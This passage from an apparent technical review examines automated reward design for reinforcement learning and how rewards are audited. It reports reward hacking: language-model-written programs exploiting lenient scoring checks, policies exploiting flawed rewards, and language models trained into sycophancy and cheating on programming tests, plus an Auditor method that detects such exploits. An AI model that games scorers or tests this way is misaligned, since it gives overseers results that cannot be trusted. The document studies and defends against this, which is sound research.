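Engineers have long run a similar search by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the results of asking other groups how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight groups that described their process had used trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Booth and colleagues then tested whether a reward that works well with one algorithm and its settings also works well with others.

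They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water, in which $F$ counts steps without hunger. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. They ranked the rewards by $F$, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again.

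The rankings barely agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. One reward gave 0.1 to an agent that was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it avoided hunger for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and for 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

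Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that people had written and trained agents on them with Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, and was highest between PPO and A2C.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for robot tasks. Some of the changes were extreme. One setting used a discount factor of 0.5, which makes a reward ten steps away count about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Noise in the averages also lowers the measured agreement, and the study used only one small grid world. Even so, agreement this low is surprising for rewards made of only four numbers.

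Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts work on the task. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The experts tried four rewards on average. The researchers then retested every reward with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid on at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. In one case, the discarded reward scored about 138,000 with DDQN and the final one about 1,000.

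The 68% figure is hard to interpret because, with four rewards and three algorithms, a participant who picked a reward at random would often have discarded one that does better with at least one of the algorithms. The study shows that people often ended up with a reward that transfers badly, but not that trial and error made their rewards worse.

Eureka could have the same problem because it uses one PPO implementation, with fixed settings for each task, both during the search and in the final five runs. The final runs therefore can't show whether a reward works only with those settings. This matters to someone who reuses the reward with another algorithm or uses it to compare algorithms, though it may not matter to an engineer who keeps the same settings.

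*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides some indirect evidence about what the search changes by measuring the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. The distance is 0 if two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. Across 40 pairings of ten simulated manipulation tasks with four systems, five rounds of search clearly reduced the distance in one case and clearly increased it in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not train better policies. These results would make sense if the search mostly finds rewards that are easier for the given algorithm to learn from, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the algorithm.

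### Errors in the task metric

Suppose that a policy's score is

$$F = G + B$$

where $G$ is how well it does what the designer wants and $B$ is the credit $F$ gives it for unwanted behaviour. If $G$ and $B$ vary independently and by the same amount among the candidates, the earlier calculation applies again, with $B$ in place of the noise. On average, half of the winner's lead comes from unwanted behaviour. The difference is that luck disappears when the winner is retrained, whereas $B$ comes back every time, because the reward itself produces the behaviour.

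Selection can also produce this behaviour when it is rare among first drafts. If 5% of generated rewards lead to a policy that exploits $F$, and the exploit outscores every solution that doesn't exploit it, the chance that at least one such reward appears and is selected is 56% with 16 candidates and 98% with 80.

Feedback then pushes the search further in the same direction. If stamping makes a simulated humanoid faster and $F$ measures speed, the reward reflection for the winner shows speed rising together with the reward terms that encourage stamping. The language model will tend to keep or strengthen those terms, even if it doesn't recognise the exploit, so the next batch starts from a reward that already produces it.

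Blind search can produce the same result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases from evolutionary computation. In one from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, selecting them for average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well.

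Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of selection more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using language models. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then generated $n$ replies to a prompt and picked the one that the imitation scored highest. As $n$ grew, the score from the stand-in for human judgment typically rose at first and later fell. They fitted the curve

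$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the replies from the model's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. The distance grows slowly, from 1.35 for the best of 16 to 1.84 for the best of 80, so a single round of selection applies fairly mild pressure. A loop that revises its winners can go further than this formula suggests. The fitted coefficients describe replies to prompts and say nothing about where the peak would be for reward code.

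A newer example comes from language models that write and revise ordinary programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined 600 logged runs of evolutionary search on five tasks. On a task of scheduling 300 database transactions, the best program scored five times as high as the best independently written one, but it had scheduled only three transactions, which the scoring program accepted. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit. After Oved and colleagues required schedules to include every transaction, that search method's advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

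On another task, a simulator calculated the cost of a data transfer from prices that the submitted program supplied, so a program could lower the calculated cost by reporting low prices. Running the program again gave the same false result. The researchers found the exploit only by comparing the submitted prices with the real ones.

### Evidence from generated rewards

These cases show that selection can spread exploits through a population of programs. There is much less direct evidence that this happens with reward code.

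Ma and colleagues had one version of Eureka revise its rewards for making a humanoid run, using a person's written comments instead of $F$ and the training statistics. In a user study, twenty people unfamiliar with the project watched two videos in random order, one of the resulting policy and one of the policy trained with the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran somewhat slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

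People preferred the reward with the lower $F$, but this result covers a single task, and the person's comments had asked for safer and more stable running. The result also doesn't show that selection made the gait worse, since the ordinary first drafts might have produced an equally bad gait.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced each one. They judged whether the policy completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved as they would expect. Nine of the 67 policies for walking and crawling humanoids reached at least 75% of the benchmark reward's target, but all nine flailed wildly and the raters judged them unnatural.

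To check whether this was specific to reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

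The scripted policies are convincing evidence that the benchmark's reward has a gap, but the ratings are weaker evidence that selection exploits it. Of 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, so low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. The clips also came from several systems, some of which select rewards by a VLM's rating instead of the benchmark's score. Across all tasks, the raters gave 75 clips a high score for completion and gave 11 of these (15%) a very low score for naturalness.

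A direct test would follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Researchers would train policies on several hundred generated rewards and score each policy on both $F$ and a second measure of what they want. They could then plot the second score of the policy with the highest $F$ against the number of candidates. If the second score levelled off or fell while $F$ kept rising, the outer loop would be exploiting $F$.

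### Cheap substitutes for the task metric

Some systems save computing time by replacing $F$ with a cheaper score in the early rounds. This adds another possible gap, between the cheap score and $F$. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, use two such substitutes to design rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd of up to 20 moving people:

1. For ten generations, a program scores each reward on recorded trajectories, with no training at all. It ranks the trajectories by a fixed rule, which puts success before progress and progress before collisions, and then checks how closely the reward's own ranking agrees.
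2. For the next 16 rounds, each of eight rewards trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model sees several measures of its behaviour and revises the reward.
3. In the last three rounds, each reward trains a full policy for 10 million steps.

All 128 small policies together need about a million steps, a tenth of what one full policy needs. These are the results when the simulated people vary in speed and size and sometimes change direction:

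| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Intrusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2 |
| EvoNav, stage 1 only | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% | not reported |
| EvoNav, stages 1 and 2 | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% | not reported |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.7 |

Most of the gain in success came before any full training, which suggests the small policies are a useful guide. The evidence for the first stage is weaker because its 0.8-point gain over the human-written reward is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

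The method assumes that rewards which rank highly in one stage also rank highly in the next. Zhao and colleagues support this with a plot showing that scores have similar distributions in all three stages. But two stages could have identical distributions and still rank the rewards in opposite orders, so rank correlations between the stages would be a better test.

The last column gives the intrusion ratio, which measures how much of the time the robot enters people's predicted paths, so lower is better. EvoNav's reward produced more successes and fewer collisions than the human-written one, but nearly twice as much intrusion, and almost three times as much when people behaved more predictably (8.9 compared with 3.1). This may be because the search's metric hardly covers intrusion. The ranking rule in the first stage doesn't include it, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a secondary measure.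 However, the human-written reward may penalise intrusion more directly, so these results don't prove that the search caused the increase.

A test that takes little compute can also be too lenient to be useful. While developing its new system, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* added a check that each reward should give more to a scripted expert than to a random policy. The check was removed because it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

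### Evolution or independent samples

If revising winning rewards amplifies exploits, an engineer might instead generate many rewards independently and pick the best. At least for ordinary programs, this sacrifices less performance than many comparisons suggest. In the runs that Oved and colleagues studied, one step of evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), because its prompt contains earlier programs. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of programs therefore give evolution about six times the language-model budget.

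Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison between evolution and sampling with equal numbers of tokens and removed the exploits they had found. Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and search method, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. Evolution was still improving at the end, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution more.

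This applies only partly to reward code. Oved and colleagues tested programs that a computer can score directly, so tokens were a reasonable measure of compute. Scoring a reward function requires a training run, which often takes far more compute than writing the function. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a search on a humanoid task took around 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. When training takes most of the compute, comparing methods at equal numbers of candidates is about right.

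The same paper makes that comparison with Eureka on ten manipulation tasks, using 16 candidates in total. On seven tasks, writing all the candidates at once or spreading them over several rounds made little difference. On three harder tasks, a single batch did worst, so feedback helped. When the task was pushing an object, the single batch seemed to do better, but the difference was within the variation between runs. These results agree with the gains Ma and colleagues reported from feedback, but suggest that easy tasks don't need it.

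The researchers also tested 30 design choices drawn from existing systems and their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. One was to save the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the final version. This choice doesn't use $F$, so it improves the policies without adding to the selection on $F$.

Independent sampling still leaves selection pressure, because the best of many samples can be an exploit. It only avoids building the next batch of samples on that exploit.

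### Checking the winner

The most useful check on a gap in $F$ is a second metric that the search never uses. In the itch-scratching task, the benchmark includes a separate reward for the patient's preferences, and the policy that pressed too hard scored poorly on it. If an engineer repeats the search until the winner scores well on the second metric, that metric becomes part of the selection, and its own gaps start to affect which reward is chosen.

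The second measure can also come from a person. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches that of the person it should serve. According to the paper, the score can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. The score also can't reveal a problem with a behaviour that nobody included in the comparison.

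Changing the environment or the learning algorithm tests whether a reward depends on the conditions of the search. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 25 of the 30 experts submitted a reward whose best policy was correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 of these rewards still had a correct best policy when food and water were in opposite corners. One reward gave 0.5 per step to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy was to stay by the water and go hungry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect this kind of failure when a robot meets situations its designer had not considered.

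Easier environments sometimes reveal more about a reward's flaws than harder ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments in which a reward might go wrong. In tests with simulated designers, the method improved rewards more than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. In one example, a self-driving car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars.

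However, changing the physics won't reveal an exploit that works regardless of the physics. For example, a humanoid that hops backwards will probably still earn a high $F$ with a little more friction.

A person watching the winner would notice the hopping immediately, and watching one policy takes only minutes. Eureka's user study suggests that untrained people can see such differences. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed much more closely on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it moved naturally (0.54).

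Video also doesn't show everything that matters. The raters' completion scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. On the patient tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, partly because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching its target. It also couldn't show how hard the tool was pressing. For such tasks, whoever reviews the winner also needs the contact forces from the simulator.

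## Whether reward code is easier to audit than a learned reward model

An engineer can also check the reward function itself instead of the policy it trained. Ma and colleagues call Eureka's rewards "white-box" code, in contrast to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and typically produces a neural network that people can't interpret.

Code has practical advantages for an auditor. A person can read the formula and see which variables it uses. A program can check the code for errors without running it, as Wang and colleagues did with MiniGrid rewards. Because Eureka's functions return every term separately, an auditor can log which term a policy is collecting. An auditor can also run the code on any chosen state, though this works for a learned reward model too.

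### Three errors in one printed reward

The reward with the faulty spin penalty, mentioned earlier, comes from a figure in which Ma and colleagues show old and new lines together. They call the code competent, and their discussion of it mentions none of the errors below. With shorter names, the revised version is roughly:

```python
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)
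closeness = exp(-10 * nearest_fingertip_distance)
spin_penalty = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0.0
reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

The spin penalty shrinks as the speed rises above the threshold, when it should grow. A hand that turns the object slightly too fast can reduce the penalty by slowing down or by speeding up, and speeding up may also get the object to its target sooner. Replacing the exponential with 1 minus the exponential would fix this.

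The rotation term has a subtler problem. Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and $q$ and $-q$ describe the same orientation. If `object_rot` equals `goal_rot`, the dot product and the rotation term are both 1. If `object_rot` equals minus `goal_rot`, the object is also exactly on target, but the dot product is −1 and the term is $e^{-30}$, practically zero. From there, the term grows as the object turns away from the target and peaks after a full turn.

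This assumes that the two variables are quaternions, which the printed function doesn't show, but a comment in another Eureka reward for the same hand describes them that way. A human-written reward for a two-handed task also applies quaternion operations to variables with the same names, and its angle calculation gives the same result for $q$ and $-q$. How often the error matters depends on how the simulator chooses the sign, which a reader can't tell from the reward code.

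The third error is the old distance term, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away and which the revision appears to replace.

A careful reader can find all three errors in a few minutes without training a policy. But the names make them easy to miss, since the code subtracts something called a penalty and adds something called a distance reward, as a reader would expect. The code also runs, so an error message wouldn't reveal them. Three short tests would:

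- Increase the spin and check that the penalty doesn't fall.
- Reverse the sign of one quaternion and check that the reward stays the same.
- Move the fingers away and check that the reward doesn't rise.

### Wrong code and good behaviour

The figure might be a simplified illustration, but Ma and colleagues also print an unmodified reward for the Shadow Hand cube with the same rotation formula. After seeing the training log, GPT-4 rated the rotation term mostly adequate and added a spin penalty that was also backwards. It described the new term as a penalty for large angular velocities, so someone who read only that description would have approved the code.

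The first draft of that reward also set a variable called `rotation_temp` to 20 and never used it. GPT-4 described it as the scale of the rotation term, but changing it would have had no effect. An ordinary code checker can flag an unused variable.

The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the backwards penalty. Each score comes from one training run, so the rise doesn't show that the penalty helped, but it evidently did no great harm. The penalty's threshold was 5 radians per second, and at 5.5 it reduced the reward by less than 0.01 per step. It would have had little effect on a policy that seldom turned the cube at speeds just above 5.

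In the human-feedback experiment, a person's written comments guided Eureka towards a humanoid gait that most users preferred, but the reward code contained errors. It picked out observations by their position in a list of 108 numbers, and some of the positions were wrong. The `feet_off_ground` term counted zeros at positions 54 and 55. According to the simulator code that Ma and colleagues print, those positions hold the forces on two joints, while the force sensor readings start at position 75. The term also summed this count across all the robots training in parallel and subtracted the same total from each robot's reward, so it could hardly discourage any single robot from jumping.

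Another term was supposed to reward alternating leg movements by measuring the difference between the first two joint angles. In the MuJoCo simulator's version of the humanoid, both joints are in the waist. If the Isaac Gym version lists its joints in the same order, the term rewarded a bent or twisted waist. Even with the right joints, a robot could have earned the reward by holding one leg in front of the other. Yet the person who watched the next policy reported that its legs were alternating.

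An auditor could have found these errors but would probably have predicted worse behaviour than the robot showed. The code's other terms, including rewards for forward speed and an upright torso, may explain the difference, along with the physics of a two-legged body.

### Rewards that look wrong

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones on the Isaac Gym tasks to see whether GPT-4 was writing new rewards or copies with cosmetic changes. For each training run, they calculated both rewards at every step the policy took and measured the correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones and scored higher. Correlations were lower on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, and the generated reward still did much better.

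One of these rewards, for the Shadow Hand, had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, compared with 1 for the human reward. Its rotation term can give the same value when the cube is on target as when it is half a turn away. The term is 1.65 times that value when the cube's quaternion is minus the target's, even though the two quaternions represent the same orientation. Another term is highest when the fingertips are more than 10 cm from the cube, although a separate penalty usually outweighs it.

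It is surprising that this reward worked at all. One possible reason is that the policy learned largely from a success bonus that Eureka adds outside the function GPT-4 writes. If so, someone auditing only the generated function would miss the most important part of the reward.

A reward for opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of about 12. One of its three terms is the exponential of 20 times the drawer's position, which rises from 1 when the drawer is closed to over 2,400 at the 0.39 m needed for success. The other two terms never exceed 1. A reviewer looking for mismatched scales would have flagged this reward, even though it trained a very good policy.

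Ma and colleagues suggest that such rewards reveal counterintuitive design principles. This may be true of the cabinet reward, in which each extra centimetre adds more reward than the last. But the Shadow Hand reward looks more like a set of errors that didn't prevent learning. Either way, an auditor who rejected every odd-looking reward would have discarded some of the best ones.

Reading all 400 candidates for one task would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. An engineer can read only the winner, which is much quicker, but a missing term is still harder to notice than a wrong one.

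Language models could help auditors read reward code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which is about scientific code, cites research in which trained critic models caught more bugs in model-written code than unaided people, though the critics also flagged some bugs that didn't exist. It cites another study in which a language model auditing AI-written research projects found many more problems when it had the code and logs than when it had only the paper. An auditor of reward code would similarly benefit from having the logged values of each reward term.

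The most direct evidence that an audit can predict what training will exploit comes from rewards for language models that write programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training in which a program earns reward by passing a set of tests. Before training, a lightweight audit estimated which tasks had tests that would accept wrong programs. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. The researchers checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives for one family of models and found that about half were actually wrong programs. The same kinds of wrong output had appeared before training, so this is better evidence about existing mistakes than about new exploits.

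### Comparing rewards without training

An auditor can't read a neural network's reward as a formula, but can still compare its outputs with those of another reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why watching a trained policy isn't enough. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, so nothing looks wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy that maximizes the same reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

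Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures the distance between two reward functions in two steps. First, it removes the effect of potential-based shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state. If shaping has raised the reward for reaching $s'$, it has lowered the average reward for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, and the two changes cancel. Second, EPIC evaluates both standardised rewards on a sample of transitions and calculates their correlation $\rho$:

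$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Ma and colleagues measured correlation without first removing the effects of shaping, so some of their low correlations may reflect differences in shaping rather than goals.

EPIC can also detect a difference between rewards that doesn't affect the best behavior in the current environment. In one small grid world, two rewards lead to the same best path if the agent always moves in the chosen direction, but to different best paths if it sometimes slips. Their EPIC distance is 0.27 because one of them penalizes falling off the path much more heavily.

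Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, using transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture of both. The last column gives the true reward collected by a policy trained on each reward, where closer to zero is better:

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True reward collected |
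|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward was associated with a good policy. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to fool such tests. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random policy rarely goes there and the expert almost never does, so on their transitions Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards, and only transitions from the mixture revealed the problem. They conclude that any black-box test of a reward is informative only about the transitions it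 includes.

Mirage is also the best argument for reward code. Written as a program, it could be the true reward plus one condition that names a location, and a reader could find that condition in seconds. If the same flaw were in a neural network, an auditor would have no such line to read and would have to come across the right location by chance.

EPIC works on reward code as well as on neural networks, since it needs only their outputs. Its main drawback is that it needs a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is usually unavailable outside benchmarks. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to compare known goals with rewards from an image-and-text model. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods, because agreement among several methods is some evidence that they are right. They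 add that interpretability research on one model could then offer some assurance about the others in its group. Agreement would be less convincing among 16 reward functions written by the same language model, because they may share a mistake.

The first step can also cause problems for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this step combines states and actions in ways the reward model never encountered in training, and that the model's outputs are inaccurate for these combinations. Reward code applies the same formula to every state, though the result can be meaningless if the state is physically impossible.

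### Looking inside a reward model

Another approach is to use the internal activations of the neural network. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did this for reward models that score a language model's replies. The method has two stages:

1. A language model called the Hacker learns to write replies that a fixed reward model scores highly. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations just before the final score and learns to distinguish good replies from exploits. The Hacker earns less when the Auditor catches it, so it has to look for exploits that are harder to detect.
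2. The researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary language model. They multiply each reward by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the reply is genuine and $\gamma$ here sets how severe the reduction is.

The Auditor's estimate $A$ averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine replies and 0.21 for 500 exploits, all with high rewards. With $\gamma = 2$, a reply with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. The reward model's own scores for the two groups were nearly identical, at 0.91 and 0.89, so the activations contained information about the exploits that the final score lacked. GPT-4, which read only the text, scored the groups 0.78 and 0.34.

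The method also improved training. Ordinary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophancy, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%. The Auditor also reduced cheating on programming tests from 56.9% to 18.4%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%. With reward code, an engineer could fix a known error like the backwards penalty by changing one line.

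The Auditor's reliability is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4% and 9% of both genuine replies and exploits, but elsewhere that it ranked a genuine reply above an exploit only 82% of the time on average. With error rates that low, the second figure would have to be higher, so the two results can't describe the same test data.

How well the Auditor works also depends on which exploits it was trained on. When trained on either sycophancy or overlong replies, it detected the other fairly well, but it detected cheating on programming tests little better than chance. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and it needs separate measurements to confirm that the good examples are good.

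Auditors without that access can change the inputs instead. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on altered inputs. For several models, replacing words with synonyms had a statistically significant effect, which suggests that these models rely partly on particular words rather than meaning.

### Low error and high regret

The usual test for a learned reward model is its accuracy on data it hasn't seen. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model can have low prediction error and still produce a policy with high regret when the policy is optimised against it. Regret is how much less true reward the policy earns than the best possible policy.

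Suppose one in 10,000 test transitions in Mirage is at the spot behind the wall. The average error is tiny, but a trained policy can go to that spot and stay there. Luo and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which a visual reward model distinguished successes from failures well overall but barely distinguished opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one.

This may seem to contradict Gleave and colleagues, who prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

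$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $K$ measures how poorly the test data cover what the optimised policies do. If a policy always visits a transition that makes up one in 10,000 of the test data, $K$ is at least 10,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of size 1 and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 16 when $K = 1$ and 160,000 when $K = 10{,}000$, which is far more than the possible total of about 100. So the guarantee is useful only if the auditor can anticipate which transitions the optimised policies will visit.

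Reward code can have the same problem. The rocking policy from the cube example exploits a formula that gives sensible rewards for nearly every ordinary attempt. With code, though, an auditor can look for such a loop in the formula before any policy exploits it.

### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study in which people or language models audited both reward code and learned reward models. The evidence for each comes from different tasks. Eureka's printed rewards contain errors, but this doesn't show how often a typical engineer would catch them.

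For a fair test, researchers could plant errors in working reward code, such as a reversed penalty or a bonus in one remote place. They should also remove some necessary terms, since omissions are harder to see in code. They would then train a neural network to reproduce the faulty rewards and give one group of auditors the code and another the network, with the best available tools and the same amount of time. They should include some rewards that look wrong but train good policies, like the one for the cabinet, so that auditors can't score well by rejecting everything unusual.

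## How a vision-language model turns images into a reward

A robot in an ordinary kitchen usually has only camera images, not the exact variables that reward code relies on, so it needs a reward computed from images. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 ways of getting one from a pretrained model. They sort the methods by what the output indicates, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. Some of the first methods used a simpler output, a measure of how well an image matched a sentence.

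### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the vectors of an image and a matching sentence point in similar directions.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP as a reward without any further training. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the vector for the current camera image and $\mathbf{g}$ the vector for a goal sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", both scaled to length 1. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

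$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

Any picture of the simulated humanoid matches most of this sentence, because it shows a humanoid robot. Only the word "kneeling" separates success from failure, so the similarity barely changes when the robot kneels. To see this in numbers, suppose that one component of each vector stands for "humanoid robot" and another for "kneeling". (Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of components without such clear meanings.) The goal sentence has the values 0.98 and 0.199. Here are three invented images:

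| Image | "Humanoid robot" | "Kneeling" | Raw similarity | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.255 | 0.9972 |
| Standing | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.245 | 0.9922 |
| Standing, better lit | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.265 | 0.9919 |

An engineer can rescale the rewards to widen the small gap of 0.01 between kneeling and standing, but irrelevant changes can change the similarity more than the robot's pose does. Better lighting makes the robot easier to recognise and raises the similarity by 0.02, so a well-lit standing robot gets the highest reward.

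Rocamonde and colleagues reduce this effect with a second sentence that describes the scene neutrally, here "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{b}$ be its vector, which is 1 and 0 in the example, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The corrected reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2$$

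where $\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to the image vector. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the raw similarity. With $\alpha = 1$, which the last column of the table uses, only the image's position along the line from "humanoid robot" to "humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Kneeling now changes the reward about 20 times as much as the lighting does, and the kneeling image comes first. The line may also leave out something relevant, so the researchers treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. Most values in between worked better than 0 or 1.

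The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to take eight poses, each from a one-sentence description. One researcher watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

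None of these results used the correction. The researchers tested it separately on kneeling, where it brought CLIP's rewards closer to human labels of the images. That is weaker evidence for the correction than training a better policy with it would be.

Model size made a large difference, though the test used only two training runs per model. The humanoid learned to kneel in both runs with the largest public CLIP model and in none with three smaller ones. But the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size, so an engineer could not have used that agreement to predict which model would be good enough.

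### Asking whether the task is done

Another approach, also from 2023, is to ask a VLM directly whether the robot has succeeded. Du and colleagues trained an existing VLM, Flamingo, to answer this question about a video. As Rocamonde and colleagues point out, they did not train any policies on its answers, so their work doesn't show how accurate the detector remains when a policy is trained to maximise its output.

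A yes-or-no answer is a sparse reward, so it gives a weak learning signal. Liang and colleagues note another limitation, which is that a detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative training examples cover. If every failure in the data shows a dropped cup, the detector may accept a cup on the wrong shelf.

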